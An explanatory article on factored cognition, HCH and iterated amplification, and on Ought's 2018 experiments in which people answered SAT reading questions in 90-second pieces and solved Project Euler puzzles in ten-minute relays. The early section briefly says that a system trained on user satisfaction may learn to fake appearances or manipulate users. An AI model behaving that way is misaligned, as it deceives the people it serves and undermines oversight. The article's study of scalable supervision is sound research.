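# Factored cognition and Ought's factored evaluation experiments with human judges

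## What factored cognition is and how a question is split among workers

Factored cognition means solving a complex thinking task by dividing it into small, mostly self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a worker (a person or a computer program) who does not see the whole. Ought, a small non-profit in San Francisco, made the idea its main research project in 2018 and tested it with people until 2020. In the early experiments participants produced answers, and in later ones they judged answers that others had produced. Ought (2018) described its aim as cutting hard questions into pieces that "individuals who don't know the big picture" could supervise. Much of the theory came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then worked at OpenAI and sat on Ought's board.

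People constantly depend on work they cannot check, a problem that is older than AI and that motivates factored cognition. In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, gave the example of someone who wears glasses and gets two expert answers about whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert says the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and the other says the surgery pays for itself over ten years. Both answers look fine to a person without medical training. The outcomes may not be known for years, and even then somebody has to interpret them. Going through the experts' reasoning is not much better, since the asker consulted them because they know things the asker doesn't. Stuhlmüller deliberately made the problem harder by assuming that the experts care only about the score, or the pay, that the asker gives their answer.

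Training adjusts a machine learning system to raise a score, and somebody has to supply that score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this training signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can supply the right label for an image. But no single person can take in enough to judge the design of a transit system or an economic policy, and the paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale". In practice, developers then fall back on something measurable that correlates with what they want. A system trained hard to raise reported user satisfaction, for instance, may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the users who do the reporting.

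Thinking is especially hard to handle with machine learning. Ought's *Our Mission* says machine learning needs a well-defined task, plenty of data and a clear objective, all of which thinking seems to lack. Ought proposed a way to supply each. The task would be answering questions, which covers nearly everything if the questions may be large. The data would be a record of what people do when they have to break their thinking into small written steps. The objective would be to take the steps that people would endorse on reflection.

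Stuhlmüller expected this to help with AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Whether a system is trying to help depends on how it makes decisions, which a supervisor who looks only at results can't see. If the system works in small steps of a kind that people endorse, a bad outcome can only arise through a chain of endorsed steps. He thought this was far from a guarantee but a much better place to start. *Factored Cognition*, a 2022 tutorial from Ought, describes a range from "process-based" systems, whose individual reasoning steps people supervise, to "outcome-based" systems, which developers train on final results alone.

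### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, starts with what a person can do in 15 minutes with a computer. She can look up facts and weigh a few considerations, but she can't explain what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken if she has never heard of that branch of physics. Now suppose she has 100 assistants who are copies of herself, each with 15 minutes to work but running so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought called this a one-step amplification. Amplification in general means making an agent more capable by letting it put subquestions to copies of itself or to other agents. This step can be repeated, so that every assistant also has 100 assistants. No one ever thinks for more than 15 minutes, but with two levels of assistants the person has 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is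 more than a year of full-time work. A third level brings the total to more than 250,000 hours.

Christiano gives an example of how splitting a question can help when a system has all the necessary facts and lacks only a plan for combining them. Suppose a question-answering system cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. It can supply three relevant facts: solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt, and a litre dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar. Someone who asks for these facts one at a time can then work out that sugar dissolves better, by a factor of more than five.

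Real copies are not fast, and a tree of people soon costs too much to run. If every worker has two helpers, a tree with ten levels below the top contains 2,047 workers. Distillation is the proposed way out: train a fast model to reproduce the answers of the slow tree. A person then works with several copies of that model, a new model learns from what they produce together, and the cycle starts again. If H is the human and A_t the model after t rounds, then

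A_(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_t)).

Only one person and a few models work at any moment. If each round of training is faithful, the model after n rounds replaces a tree of workers n levels deep.

Christiano and colleagues built a small version of this loop. Their model, X, starts out answering at random. H breaks a question into subquestions, X answers them, and H combines the answers. A second model learns to imitate H's part so that H isn't needed every time, and X trains on the answers that this imitator and X produce together. X first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided, then the ones those answers make easy, and so on. On five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations per puzzle of how to split a question,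 while direct training took tens of millions of examples.

However, no human took part in the experiments. A short hand-written program played H, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They also found that the combined system was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X was on the level above. This is because each correct answer at the deeper level requires several correct answers from the level above. The finished model learns to produce the tree's answers, possibly by quite different means, so the visible steps that made the scheme attractive for alignment may be gone after training. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this and thought developers would have to look inside the trained model to confirm that it still behaves as the tree did.

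The construction assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a weak assumption, because even ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one provide something to learn from, however inefficient the arrangement. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage their careers or conflicts, as they would in a human organisation. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, a person could have copies look separately at usefulness, cost and possible risks, then split each of these again (construction cost, maintenance cost, disruption during building) until the questions are small.

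OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the public announcement of this work, splits the assumption into two. People must be able to identify the parts of a task, and they must be able to do very small instances of it themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In its example, a person divides the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The third part may not get smaller when the first two are divided further, because it involves both kinds of attack at once.

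Factored cognition approximates an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is an unlimited tree of humans, each of whom can consult further humans of the same kind. Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short essay first posted in January 2016. In his example, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as the best definition he then had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and he added that it had plenty of problems.

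Christiano's readers pointed out that if Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the question is passed along forever and nobody works on it. To prevent this, Hugh should answer the questions he can and split only the others, always into smaller questions. Readers also worried that more than one pattern of behaviour may fit the definition of HCH. For instance, HCH might give an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition does not determine a single solution, and that excluding the bad solutions would take work.

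One reader asked how much a finite tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had ten queries and a day to think. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, provided the workers could pass around references to large pieces of data, but he said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree uses over a billion days of human thought, or about three million years. The reader still doubted it, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. If that is right, nobody in the tree ever understands general relativity, and the understanding has to be spread across many people who each hold a small part of it. Christiano had written that a similar case, in which such people must together write a textbook on the subject, sounded like a hard problem.

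### Inside a workspace

Ought's version of the scheme uses ordinary people instead of ideal copies and gives each of them a workspace, a small context that holds a question, some notes, and the answers to any subquestions so far. A worker can reply to the question, take notes, or ask a subquestion. Replying closes the workspace, while asking a subquestion opens a new one for a different worker, who can take the same three actions.

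Information moves between workspaces only through the questions passed down and the answers passed up. A worker does not learn the top question unless the wording of her own reveals it, and she cannot ask a neighbour. Stuhlmüller suggested limiting each workspace to about 15 minutes. The short limit and the change of worker both force people to write down in a workspace anything the group needs to know, because whatever a worker has understood but not written down is lost when she leaves. This makes the thinking available for a machine to learn from, but it is also the main reason to doubt that the scheme will work on hard problems, where people rely heavily on knowledge they couldn't write down.

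Human workers take time to answer a subquestion, so the design has to specify what happens to the asker's time limit while she waits. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a March 2018 review of possible designs, compares the options. Stopping her clock gives her more time to think than the limit allows. Having her write a small program in advance to combine the answers means she can't reconsider the question once they arrive. Ought preferred to stop the clock and hand the workspace to a new worker at each subquestion. In this strict version, even one small question passes through several workers, and each new worker has only the notes to go on.

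Each workspace has a budget that limits the number of calls to human workers and so keeps the tree finite. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of her budget it may use, and she gets back whatever is unused. With a budget of 20, she might allow 15 for the part that looks hard and 2 for a quick look-up. She has to choose these amounts before anyone has looked into either part.

So far every message must be short enough to read, which excludes most interesting questions. A worker cannot ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car if the question has to contain the whole novel, and workers cannot reply with a long essay or sort a list of a million items. Pointers solve this problem because they are references to data that a worker can pass on without reading it. When one worker puts square brackets around part of a question, the next worker sees only a label, such as #1, which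 she can open or use unopened in a subquestion of her own. A book becomes a chain in which each label opens to a sentence or two and another label for the rest. A worker can therefore start reading a thousand-page novel, stop after three sentences, and delegate what remains.

Pointers also let a group reuse its work. If a worker chose what to do without opening #1, her choice didn't depend on its contents, so a program can store the choice and apply it next time without asking anyone, even if #1 contains something different. Ought's example is finding the length of a list. The worker asks whether the list is empty. If it is, the length is 0. If not, she asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. Apart from the elementary look-ups and additions, two stored responses are enough to handle lists of any length.

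This process can be described formally with two components, the human policy and the transition function. The human policy maps contexts to actions, so given the contents of a workspace, it returns the worker's next action. It has no memory, because the action may depend only on what is in the workspace. The transition function takes a context and an action and returns the new contexts that result. If the action is to ask a subquestion, it returns both the old workspace with the subquestion added and a new workspace for whoever will answer it. Applying the two components in turn, repeatedly, grows the tree. This description treats all workers as interchangeable, a simplification that Stuhlmüller called obviously false.

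The length of workers' messages is a design choice. Short messages are easier for a machine to imitate and leave less room to mislead the reader, but longer ones preserve more context. Stuhlmüller left the best length to be determined by experiment, and guessed that it was at least somewhat longer than the one or two sentences he used in his examples.

### Multiplying 351 by 5019

The taxonomy uses as its example a multiplication that most people could do on paper, which makes it easy to see what each worker knows. The letters in this table label four separate workers.

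| Worker | Question in the workspace | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,761,669 |
| B | What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| C | What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| D | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? | 1,761,669 |

To multiply 351 by 5019, Worker A splits 351 into 300 + 50 + 1. She asks B for 300 × 5019 and C for 50 × 5019, and works out 1 × 5019 herself. B may split the question further by asking another worker for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros to the reply. Once B and C have both replied, A asks D to add the three products, and she returns D's sum as her answer. B and C don't know that the original problem involves 351, and D doesn't know that it was a multiplication.

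With pointers, A would ask for [300] × [5019], and the next worker would see #1 × #2. That worker might first ask someone whether #1 equals 1. If the answer is yes, the worker can return #2 as the product without learning which number it stands for.

Mistakes pass between workers as easily as correct answers do. Suppose C swaps two digits and replies 250,590. D adds correctly, A passes the sum on, and the group answers 1,761,309, which looks as plausible as the right answer, even though everyone except C did the job properly. Ought acknowledged that a mistake by the worker at the top makes the final answer wrong, and that a mistake further down can too if the people who use it are not careful. With more calls, it is more likely that at least one goes wrong, so a larger tree needs more reliability as well as more capability.

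One proposed remedy was to keep every workspace open after its first reply so that later workers could improve it, and to flag the workspaces above and below for review whenever something changed. Another, which Ought called reflection, was to give workers a pointer to the entire tree so that they could ask questions about it. Reflection addresses a subtler failure than an arithmetic error, in which every step looks right to the worker doing it but the overall result is wrong. However, workers inspecting the tree would also see only small portions of it. To reason well about a huge computation, the group would already need much of the skill at combining local work that it lacked when the failure occurred.

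### A chain of workers or a tree

A tree is not the only way to stretch a 15-minute worker. In iteration, one worker follows another on the same question. Write H(x, k, s) for what a worker does with a question x when k calls remain after hers and her predecessor has left the partial answer s. Three workers in a row then give

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

One reads this from the inside out. The innermost worker begins with a blank start, marked "init", and leaves notes. The next improves on them, and the last one answers. In recursion a worker calls on others instead, and they may call on others again, up to a total of n calls:

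f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n).

Remove the limit and the result is HCH.

In a chain, every worker sees the original question and can correct earlier work, but must first read the notes left by previous workers. Those notes must stay short enough for a person to absorb in a few minutes, with time left to add something. In a tree, the total amount of work can grow without giving any one worker more to read, but the worker at the top has to choose a good way to split the question while knowing almost nothing about what it involves.

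### Why being able to run any program is not enough

With pointers, both the chain and the tree are computationally universal, meaning they can carry out any procedure a computer can. In one proof, the workers simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape according to a fixed table of rules. Each worker performs one step by reading one square of the tape, consulting the table, writing a symbol, and passing on a pointer to the neighbouring square. Alternatively, the workers can act as an interpreter for Scheme, a simple programming language that handles data in a similar way to Ought's system.

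The workers in the Turing machine only follow a table of rules that someone else wrote, so the example doesn't show that workers could answer questions for which nobody has such a table. Factored cognition is supposed to answer those questions, which means its workers must also find the right procedure, working in 15-minute pieces. Stuhlmüller likewise concluded that if the tree fails at a problem, it will be because short-sighted workers could not come up with the necessary program together, not because the tree could not run it.

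For example, any worker who reads a language can tell directly whether one sentence in it contradicts another. A scheme meant to go beyond what its workers know would also have to handle a language that none of them can read, by building up the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts through an enormous number of small tasks. Stuhlmüller expected that finding the right split would be substantially harder than judging the sentences. He was less troubled by the number of tasks, because distillation would replace the full tree of tasks with a fast model, so nobody would have to run the full tree.

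He hoped to find procedures by using the tree of questions to work out how to approach a problem. A worker can first ask what approach to take to problem #1, receive a plan as #2, and then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. The plan improves with more budget for the question about approaches, and a worker can also ask how best to look for approaches. He considered this the most important pattern. He later admitted to a sleight of hand in his examples, which showed people splitting particular problems by ordinary know-how. To solve problems far beyond them, workers would have to write down a general method for learning and for reasoning with new concepts, which seemed to him harder to get right.

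### What Ought set out to learn

Ought's work centred on two questions about splitting problems. The first is whether a tree of workers, each with a narrow view of the problem, can match what one person achieves by working on it for a long time, for essentially all important tasks. The second is whether a large enough tree can outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. Alignment needs the answer to both to be yes. A tree that did worse than one person working for a long time would supervise poorly a machine that outperforms that person. Even if the tree did better than one person, a limit on how far it could improve would eventually leave it unable to judge more capable machines.

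Stuhlmüller picked test problems that he expected to be hard for such a tree. The clearest example is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point, a reader has usually solved many simpler exercises and built up concepts and a feel for what tends to work. Workers with 15 minutes each start without this background and have no time to acquire it. Somebody would have to write down the reader's understanding in pieces that strangers can use, and Stuhlmüller said that it was not entirely clear to him how. He suggested starting with the statements in the relevant chapters and turning each into a detailed structure of pointers that represents its meaning, so that workers could later ask whether one statement implies another. As he noted, this resembles the symbolic AI of earlier decades, which tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules and failed. He thought the main advantage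 of his scheme was that it could use absurdly large computations, because nobody would ever run them in full.

Other problems challenge the scheme in different ways. People sometimes solve a puzzle the morning after giving up on it, and it is unclear whether a group could solve such a puzzle if nobody spent more than 15 minutes on it. Someone who checks a politician's claim makes many small adjustments to an overall impression that she could not easily put into words, whereas a tree of workers has to combine the evidence explicitly. Answering "Where should I go on vacation?" requires a conversation with the person asking, who may change her mind during it. Sorting a user's tasks by priority would test whether workers can reason about what to work on next, a skill they also need for running the tree itself.

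A failure on such problems would be hard to interpret, because we could learn little about a tree of a million workers from ten people who cannot solve a textbook exercise in 15-minute pieces. Ought knew this and planned from early on to reach larger trees by storing and reusing answers and, eventually, by automating parts of the work. A success would be far more informative, because it would show people doing what Christiano and colleagues had to assume was possible.

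Stuhlmüller also later decided that he had described the project too loosely in 2018. He wrote that factored cognition is a research question about whether, and how, complex thinking can be divided into fairly small pieces that each make sense on their own. The question is relevant to alignment, but factored cognition is not an alignment method. Even if thinking can be divided this way, researchers still need a way to train an AI system on the result and a reason to trust what the training produces. A favourable answer would also be useful to anyone who delegates mental work, with or without machines. The question was disputed then and still is.

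By mid-2018 there was almost no evidence on the question. Ought had built two prototypes: Mosaic, a web application in which users could write trees of questions with pointers, and Patchwork, a command-line program. The only trials were informal ones in Mosaic with a single user, who did the entire breakdown and so knew the whole question at every step. Ought conceded that it should already have run basic tests with several people. It planned to do so within two months, with about five participants and a human manager to hand out the pieces, to learn how much harder the work becomes when the workers are isolated from one another.

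## Reading-test questions answered in 90-second pieces, 2018

Ought ran its planned group tests in November and December 2018, holding seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week. In each session, 7 to 10 people used Mosaic to answer questions together. The participants were volunteers from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI alignment non-profit in Berkeley) and similar organisations. They spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy and giving feedback. All but one of the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In every session before the last, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

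Questions about a text make a natural first test because the text can contain more than any one worker has time to take in. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* therefore lists questions about books first among its proposed tests, such as "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?" Ought also wanted tasks to be no more complex than necessary, so that a tree could finish them with few calls to workers. SAT passages offer the same kind of task on a much smaller scale. The paper test then in use had passages of 500 to 750 words and gave students 65 minutes for 52 four-option questions, according to the Illinois State Board of Education's *2020-21 SAT Test Day Schedule*. Today's SAT would be less suitable because its passages have at most 150 words and one question each, as *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues,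 2026) explains.

A published practice-test question on a passage from George Eliot's novel *Silas Marner* shows what splitting involves. Silas is a miserly weaver who loses his gold and adopts a child. Test-takers must identify how the narrator conveys what he was like before the adoption, and the correct option is that the narrator depicts his gold as requiring certain behaviour from him. In Mosaic, the worker at the top could put the passage behind a pointer and ask four others to check one option each against it. The one who gets the correct option might ask other workers how individual sentences describe the gold. One worker opens a sentence in which the gold "needed nothing" and replies that it made no demands. Another opens a later sentence, in which the gold "had asked that he should sit weaving longer and longer", and replies that it did. Someone reading the whole page sees that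 the gold, unlike the child, needed no care but still kept Silas at his loom. In the tree, a worker has to notice that the replies conflict and use more of the budget to find out why.

### What Mosaic enforced

Assigning the pieces was harder for a human manager than Ought had expected, so Zak Miller, a web developer working with Ought, added an automatic scheduler to Mosaic. It kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure that people resolved subquestions before returning to the questions that depended on them. This order prevents people from wasting turns on questions whose subquestions are unanswered, but it also limits how much extra participants can speed up a tree, because answers have to move up one level at a time.

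Mosaic measured each workspace's budget in time rather than in calls to workers. The 90-second limit was meant to make people split the work. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, even the shortest SAT passage takes two minutes to read, so nobody could read it and answer within the limit.

Miller also limited the number of characters that could enter and leave a workspace. This forces people to split the work differently, by restricting how much each person can learn and pass on, however long they take.

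The last major addition was the oracle, a participant with an unlimited budget and full background information. When it is already clear that workers could answer a subquestion by splitting it further, Ought learns little from watching them do so. An oracle answers such questions directly, so the other participants can work on the branches where splitting might fail.

This saves a lot of time, but somebody has to judge beforehand which branches are safe to give to an oracle. In the *Silas Marner* example, asking what one sentence says about the gold looks routine. But an oracle who has read the passage would probably explain that the gold needed no care but still ruled Silas's life, and the conflict between the two replies would never come up. The group would then reach the right answer with help at the point where isolated workers might have gone wrong.

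Mosaic couldn't yet store people's actions and reuse them, so participants in the reading sessions had to do each step by hand, even if someone had just done the same thing elsewhere in the tree. Ought was developing this kind of reuse separately in Affable, a command-line program by the research engineer Derek Elkins. After Elkins worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could use his recorded actions to evaluate every later expression without asking a person.

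### One to two hours for a ten-minute question

In the second session, which Ought described in the most detail, the group worked on five SAT questions and produced one tree for each. Each participant saw one workspace at a time. Participants also discussed strategy and problems in a chat, and Ought collected their suggestions in a document that grew from session to session.

Over the seven sessions, Ought found that groups splitting up a reading question needed at least one to two hours to answer what one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes. Since each session lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought predicted that with more time they could solve many or all of them.

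If the quicker questions also had the quicker trees, splitting made the work at least twelve times slower, though this figure is rough. It is unclear whether the one to two hours are clock time or everyone's combined working time. If they are combined working time, a tree took at least 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds, compared with fewer than seven for ten minutes of one person's work. If they are clock time, with several people working on the same tree, the combined working time was even longer.

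The comparison with one person also depends on how many questions she answers. The SAT allows an average of 75 seconds per question, far less than Ought's 5 to 10 minutes, probably because students read a passage once and then answer about ten questions on it, while someone with a single question has to read the whole passage to answer it. Students can also use what they remember from earlier questions, whereas isolated workers have only what somebody has written down and may have to return to the same sentences for every question. One to two hours per question is roughly 50 to 100 times as long as the SAT allows.

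A slowdown of this size makes factored cognition hard to test with people, because an unfinished tree doesn't show whether the group would have reached the right answer, and these questions were already much easier than the ones factored cognition is supposed to handle. The slowdown doesn't refute factored cognition as a plan for AI, since a trained model would eventually replace the slow tree.

### Limiting characters instead of time

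The 90-second limit forced people to split their work, but Ought concluded that it also made them frantic, which might make the problem unnecessarily hard. A participant could fail at a manageable piece of the problem because she read or typed slowly. Ought became more optimistic about limiting the number of characters, for example to at most 400 into a workspace and 400 out.

Four hundred characters is about 70 words, or roughly a tenth of an SAT passage. A worker under this limit still cannot see the whole text, but she has time to reread her part and word her reply carefully. The change alters what the experiment tests. A short time limit prevents participants from slowly building up an understanding of a difficult idea, which was the obstacle Stuhlmüller had in mind when he proposed the textbook exercise. Without a time limit, a participant can think about her 70 words for as long as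 she likes. This probably matters little for a reading question, where the difficulty lies mostly in connecting distant parts of a text, but it could matter a great deal for a mathematics problem.

In early trials among its own staff, Ought also asked participants to leave some of their time unused and to avoid opening too many pointers. It dropped these rules to make taking part simpler, and people could then do anything that Mosaic allowed. Any restrictions therefore had to be built into the software, and Ought's settings determined how finely people had to split a question.

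Splitting questions was a skill that people had to learn, and Ought decided it needed a mostly fixed group who could practise together and improve their strategies. A participant who attended every session would have had at most seven hours of practice, including the discussions. The first trees may therefore reflect the participants' inexperience more than the method itself.

The group also needed shared norms, such as whether a worker should use all the time she has for a branch or return what she doesn't think she can use well. Either rule could work if everyone follows it. If they don't, the person who asked the question can't tell whether a quick reply with time left over means that the question was easy or that the worker gave up, and has no way to ask. Participants proposed several norms, but by the end of 2018 they still did not consistently agree on them or follow them.

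### "Neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard"

Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, but wrote that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It felt confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and time. However, getting this far had taken repeated adjustment to one kind of problem, and Ought thought the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulties of factored cognition.

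Ought called the sessions exploratory, meaning that it ran them to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions, and did not expect substantial evidence for or against the idea. Stuhlmüller later wrote that he had kept them small and invited people who already knew the research because it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest, and he wanted good feedback on the set-up before collecting data. The set-up changed a lot from week to week as a result, so the seven sessions were not seven runs of one experiment.

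The sessions had no control group. To measure how splitting the questions affected time and accuracy, Ought would have needed similar people to answer the same questions alone. A group that could share everything it knew would also have been a useful comparison, since some of the delay may come simply from having eight people work on one question through a web application.

A third comparison, specific to reading tests, would be with people who never see the passage. Someone who guesses at random on five questions with four options each has about a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one right, and people usually do better than random. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply to critics in *Psychological Science*, describes experiments by Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager (1991) in which test takers answered many SAT reading questions correctly without the passages. The people who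 did well without the passages also tended to do well with them. The critics, Freedle and Kostin, replied in 1994 that features of the passages explained much of the difference in difficulty between questions. The experiments used an older version of the SAT, but they show why a correct answer from a tree is weak evidence that the workers pieced the passage together.

The participants were probably not as isolated from one another as the theory requires. At 90 seconds a turn, one person could take up to 40 turns in an hour, or an average of eight on each of five trees. Someone who keeps returning to the same tree can gradually piece together the passage and the question, and the scheduler's published rules didn't prevent this. People could also pick up context from the chat. This would all make the task easier, so it casts doubt on the successes but doesn't explain why so many trees remained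 unfinished.

The volunteers came from AI research organisations and understood the purpose of the experiment, so they were presumably good readers and willing to put up with an awkward procedure. The groups are therefore unlikely to have finished so little because the questions were too hard for them. Ordinary paid workers might have done worse, at least at first, and Stuhlmüller planned to run longer sessions with contractors later.

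Each participant could probably have answered any of these questions alone in ten minutes, so even a perfect group score could have shown only that splitting the work doesn't have to make people worse at it. Ought intended to move on to other subjects and to split the work into smaller pieces, closer to what a machine could learn from.

But the size of the trees became an obstacle. Ought concluded in *What we do and why* (2019) that producing answers this way takes extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Oracles could stand in for most of the branches, but someone still had to choose which ones to leave to ordinary participants. Ought considered giving that choice to an adversary who wins by finding a case where splitting the question fails. It noticed that this was close to having people judge experts' answers, and in March 2019 it switched its experiments to judging.

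## Programming puzzles passed on every ten minutes, 2018

In the autumn of 2018 Ought also ran an experiment called Relay, which used a chain of workers instead of a tree. Each player worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then handed it to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Participants gave Ought roughly 100 hours in this period, about half of them to Relay and the rest to the Mosaic sessions. Ben Goldhaber, a contractor who built the software, led the project. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, who wanted to know how much slower people become when they have to work in ten-minute turns.

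The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a short program. One of the simpler ones is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players could enter an answer on the site and learn at once whether it was right, so Ought didn't need anyone to judge the results. Goldhaber estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and he expected a relay to take substantially longer.

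The first player saw only the puzzle, a blank shared document for notes, and an editor for writing and running code. Later players also saw any notes and code earlier players had left. Ought called this kind of chain "iteration". Apart from the time limit, people using Relay could work as they liked. Nobody had to split the puzzle into parts, and everyone could read all of it. Ought wanted to see what methods people would invent when the software didn't impose Mosaic's structure of questions and subquestions.

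### Four puzzles solved out of 40

At the end of 2018, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and taken 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work. They solved four of the puzzles. Goldhaber's fuller write-up from 2020 reports 103 volunteers and 48 hours, again with 40 puzzles begun and four solved.

He estimated that one person would have needed 13 to 60 hours to solve all 40 puzzles. The relay players spent a total within that range and solved a tenth of them. However, the average puzzle received only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 puzzles received fewer than five turns. A person working alone would often have failed too if they had given up after 40 minutes, so those 15 puzzles provide little evidence about relays, and the longer chains are more informative.

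### Prize Strings

In Prize Strings, one of the four solved puzzles, a school gives a prize for good attendance. Each day a child is on time, late or absent, and a child who is late more than once or absent three days in a row loses the prize. The task is to count the possible 30-day records that earn a prize. About 206 trillion records are possible, too many to check one by one in ten minutes.

A much shorter method builds the records one day at a time. What can be added to a record the next day depends only on whether the child has already been late and whether the record currently ends in zero, one or two absences, which makes six kinds of record. A program keeps a running total for each kind and updates all six totals 30 times.

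Relay players got the answer in three turns, each player building quickly on the previous one's work. The puzzle probably suited them because a player can explain this method in a few sentences. The puzzle also states that 43 of the 81 possible records for a four-day period earn a prize. A new player can run the program on the four-day case and check that it gives 43, without trusting the stranger who wrote it.

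Somers (2011), in *Project Euler problem 191*, describes solving the same puzzle alone in seven to ten hours. He spent most of that time trying to count the records that lose the prize, and only later thought of adding one day at a time. The four-day example helped him too. His first attempt ruled out 13 records instead of 38, so he knew immediately that he had missed something. He guessed that someone who had solved many similar puzzles would need less than an hour. The three relay players took half an hour at most, so they did about as well as his estimate for a practised person working alone, and far better than Somers.

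### A Scoop of Blancmange

Thirteen turns on another puzzle produced an answer that was wrong by about 0.00000001. Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009) asks for the area that lies both inside a certain circle and under the blancmange curve, a jagged, pudding-shaped curve with the formula

y = s(x) + s(2x)/2 + s(4x)/4 + s(8x)/8 + …,

where s(x) is the distance from x to the nearest whole number. One can approximate the area by cutting it into thin vertical strips and adding them up. Project Euler wants eight decimal places, so the relay missed by a single unit in the last one.

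Goldhaber called the puzzle "technically unsolved", and it isn't among the four successes. The players had evidently found a sound method and needed only a little more precision. But a player who enters an answer like this learns only that it is wrong, and a player who takes over at that point can't tell whether the method is faulty or the strips are too wide. She could find out by making the strips thinner and checking whether the last digit changes, if she understands the program well enough to edit it.

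On a third puzzle, Empty Chairs, seven players made significant progress on a mathematical solution but did not finish it. Counting only solved puzzles therefore understates how much the chains achieved.

### The bug that survived a chain of 41 players

The longest chain worked on a puzzle that Goldhaber called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656. The puzzle, Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, is to count the step numbers below 10^40 that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Forty-one players worked on it for nearly seven hours in total, more than four times the 90 minutes that Goldhaber allowed one person for a hard puzzle. They made substantial progress but never got the right answer, probably because of a mistake in one line of code.

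Brumme's *Problem 178* gives a correct program that shows what the faulty line was for. The program builds numbers digit by digit and keeps a yes-or-no mark for each digit from 0 to 9 to record whether it has appeared. It counts a finished number only if all ten marks are "yes". The relay's code kept similar marks, but the faulty line set the mark for a number's first digit to "no".

In a program that otherwise works like Brumme's, this mistake does surprisingly little damage. If a number starts with 4, it can't reach both 0 and 9 without passing through 4 again, because each digit differs from the next by one. The program marks the 4 then. The same is true for every first digit from 1 to 8. The program misses only the numbers that start with 9 and don't contain another 9, such as 9876543210. It runs normally and prints a very large total, and nobody can tell from the total alone that it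 is too small.

Counting the ten-digit numbers that qualify is a small test that would expose the mistake. The correct count is 1, because the digits have to run straight down from 9 to 0, which gives only 9876543210. A program with this bug gives 0. Unlike Prize Strings, the puzzle doesn't supply a worked case, so a player would have to think of the test herself.

Without such a test, someone has to find the bug by reading the code, which is hard to do in ten minutes. A new player must read the puzzle and the notes and work out how a stranger's program is supposed to behave before she can notice a line that does something else. If she gets halfway through and finds nothing wrong, the next player starts again from the top, unless she has written down which lines she checked and the next player believes her. A single programmer would know the code well after seven hours on the puzzle, but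 nobody in the relay had more than ten minutes with it. Ought noted that players found it hard to be confident in code written by strangers, and that some players did introduce bugs.

Every later player was free to fix the faulty line, which is an advantage chains have over trees. The 41-player chain suggests that this freedom helps little when workers don't have time to understand earlier work.

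### Notes for the next player

Several habits seemed to help. Players spent part of their turn preparing for the next one by tidying the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms. They also wrote tests for parts of the problem and kept a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start and which needed to be made more concrete. Early on, players began to label their notes with square brackets and strike out passages that others could skip. The document for Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, a puzzle about prime numbers, became so messy that some players used their turns to clean it up and write out the next steps.

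Ought thought these ideas were reasonable but did not believe it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best. Following them also takes time from the puzzle, since a player who tidies the notes for five minutes has only five left to work on it. Players also have to judge their turn by the position they leave the next player in, which Ought found usually took several attempts to learn.

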